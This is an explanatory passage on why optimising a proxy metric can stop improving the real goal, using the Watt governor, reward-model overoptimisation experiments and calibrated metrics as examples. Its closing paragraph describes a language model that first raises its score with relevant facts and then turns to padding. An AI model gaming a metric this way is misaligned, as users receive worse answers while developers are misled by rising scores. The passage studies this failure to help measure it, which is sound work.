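*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, argues that correlation is the wrong thing to check. Its example is the Watt governor, a feedback device that adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimising a proxy also relies on feedback, since developers keep making changes that raise the proxy M and hope that the goal G will rise to match. On this view, optimisation stops being useful when improvements in M no longer bring matching improvements in G.

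The office example supports this, since output did not rise when everyone worked longer hours, even though the correlation remained. In the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, the correlation fades but the goal still improves. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy and gold scores rose together until the gold score peaked, after which further gains on the proxy made the answers worse.

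Checking for a match requires measuring the goal, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. A partial solution is to measure the goal occasionally and use the results to correct a metric that is easier to measure. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) develops calibrated metrics of this sort for slow outcomes such as user satisfaction.

A proxy that has tracked the goal so far can also stop tracking it if the system starts to raise the proxy in a new way. A language model might first raise its score by adding relevant facts, which also improves quality, and then turn to padding when it runs out of easy facts to add.
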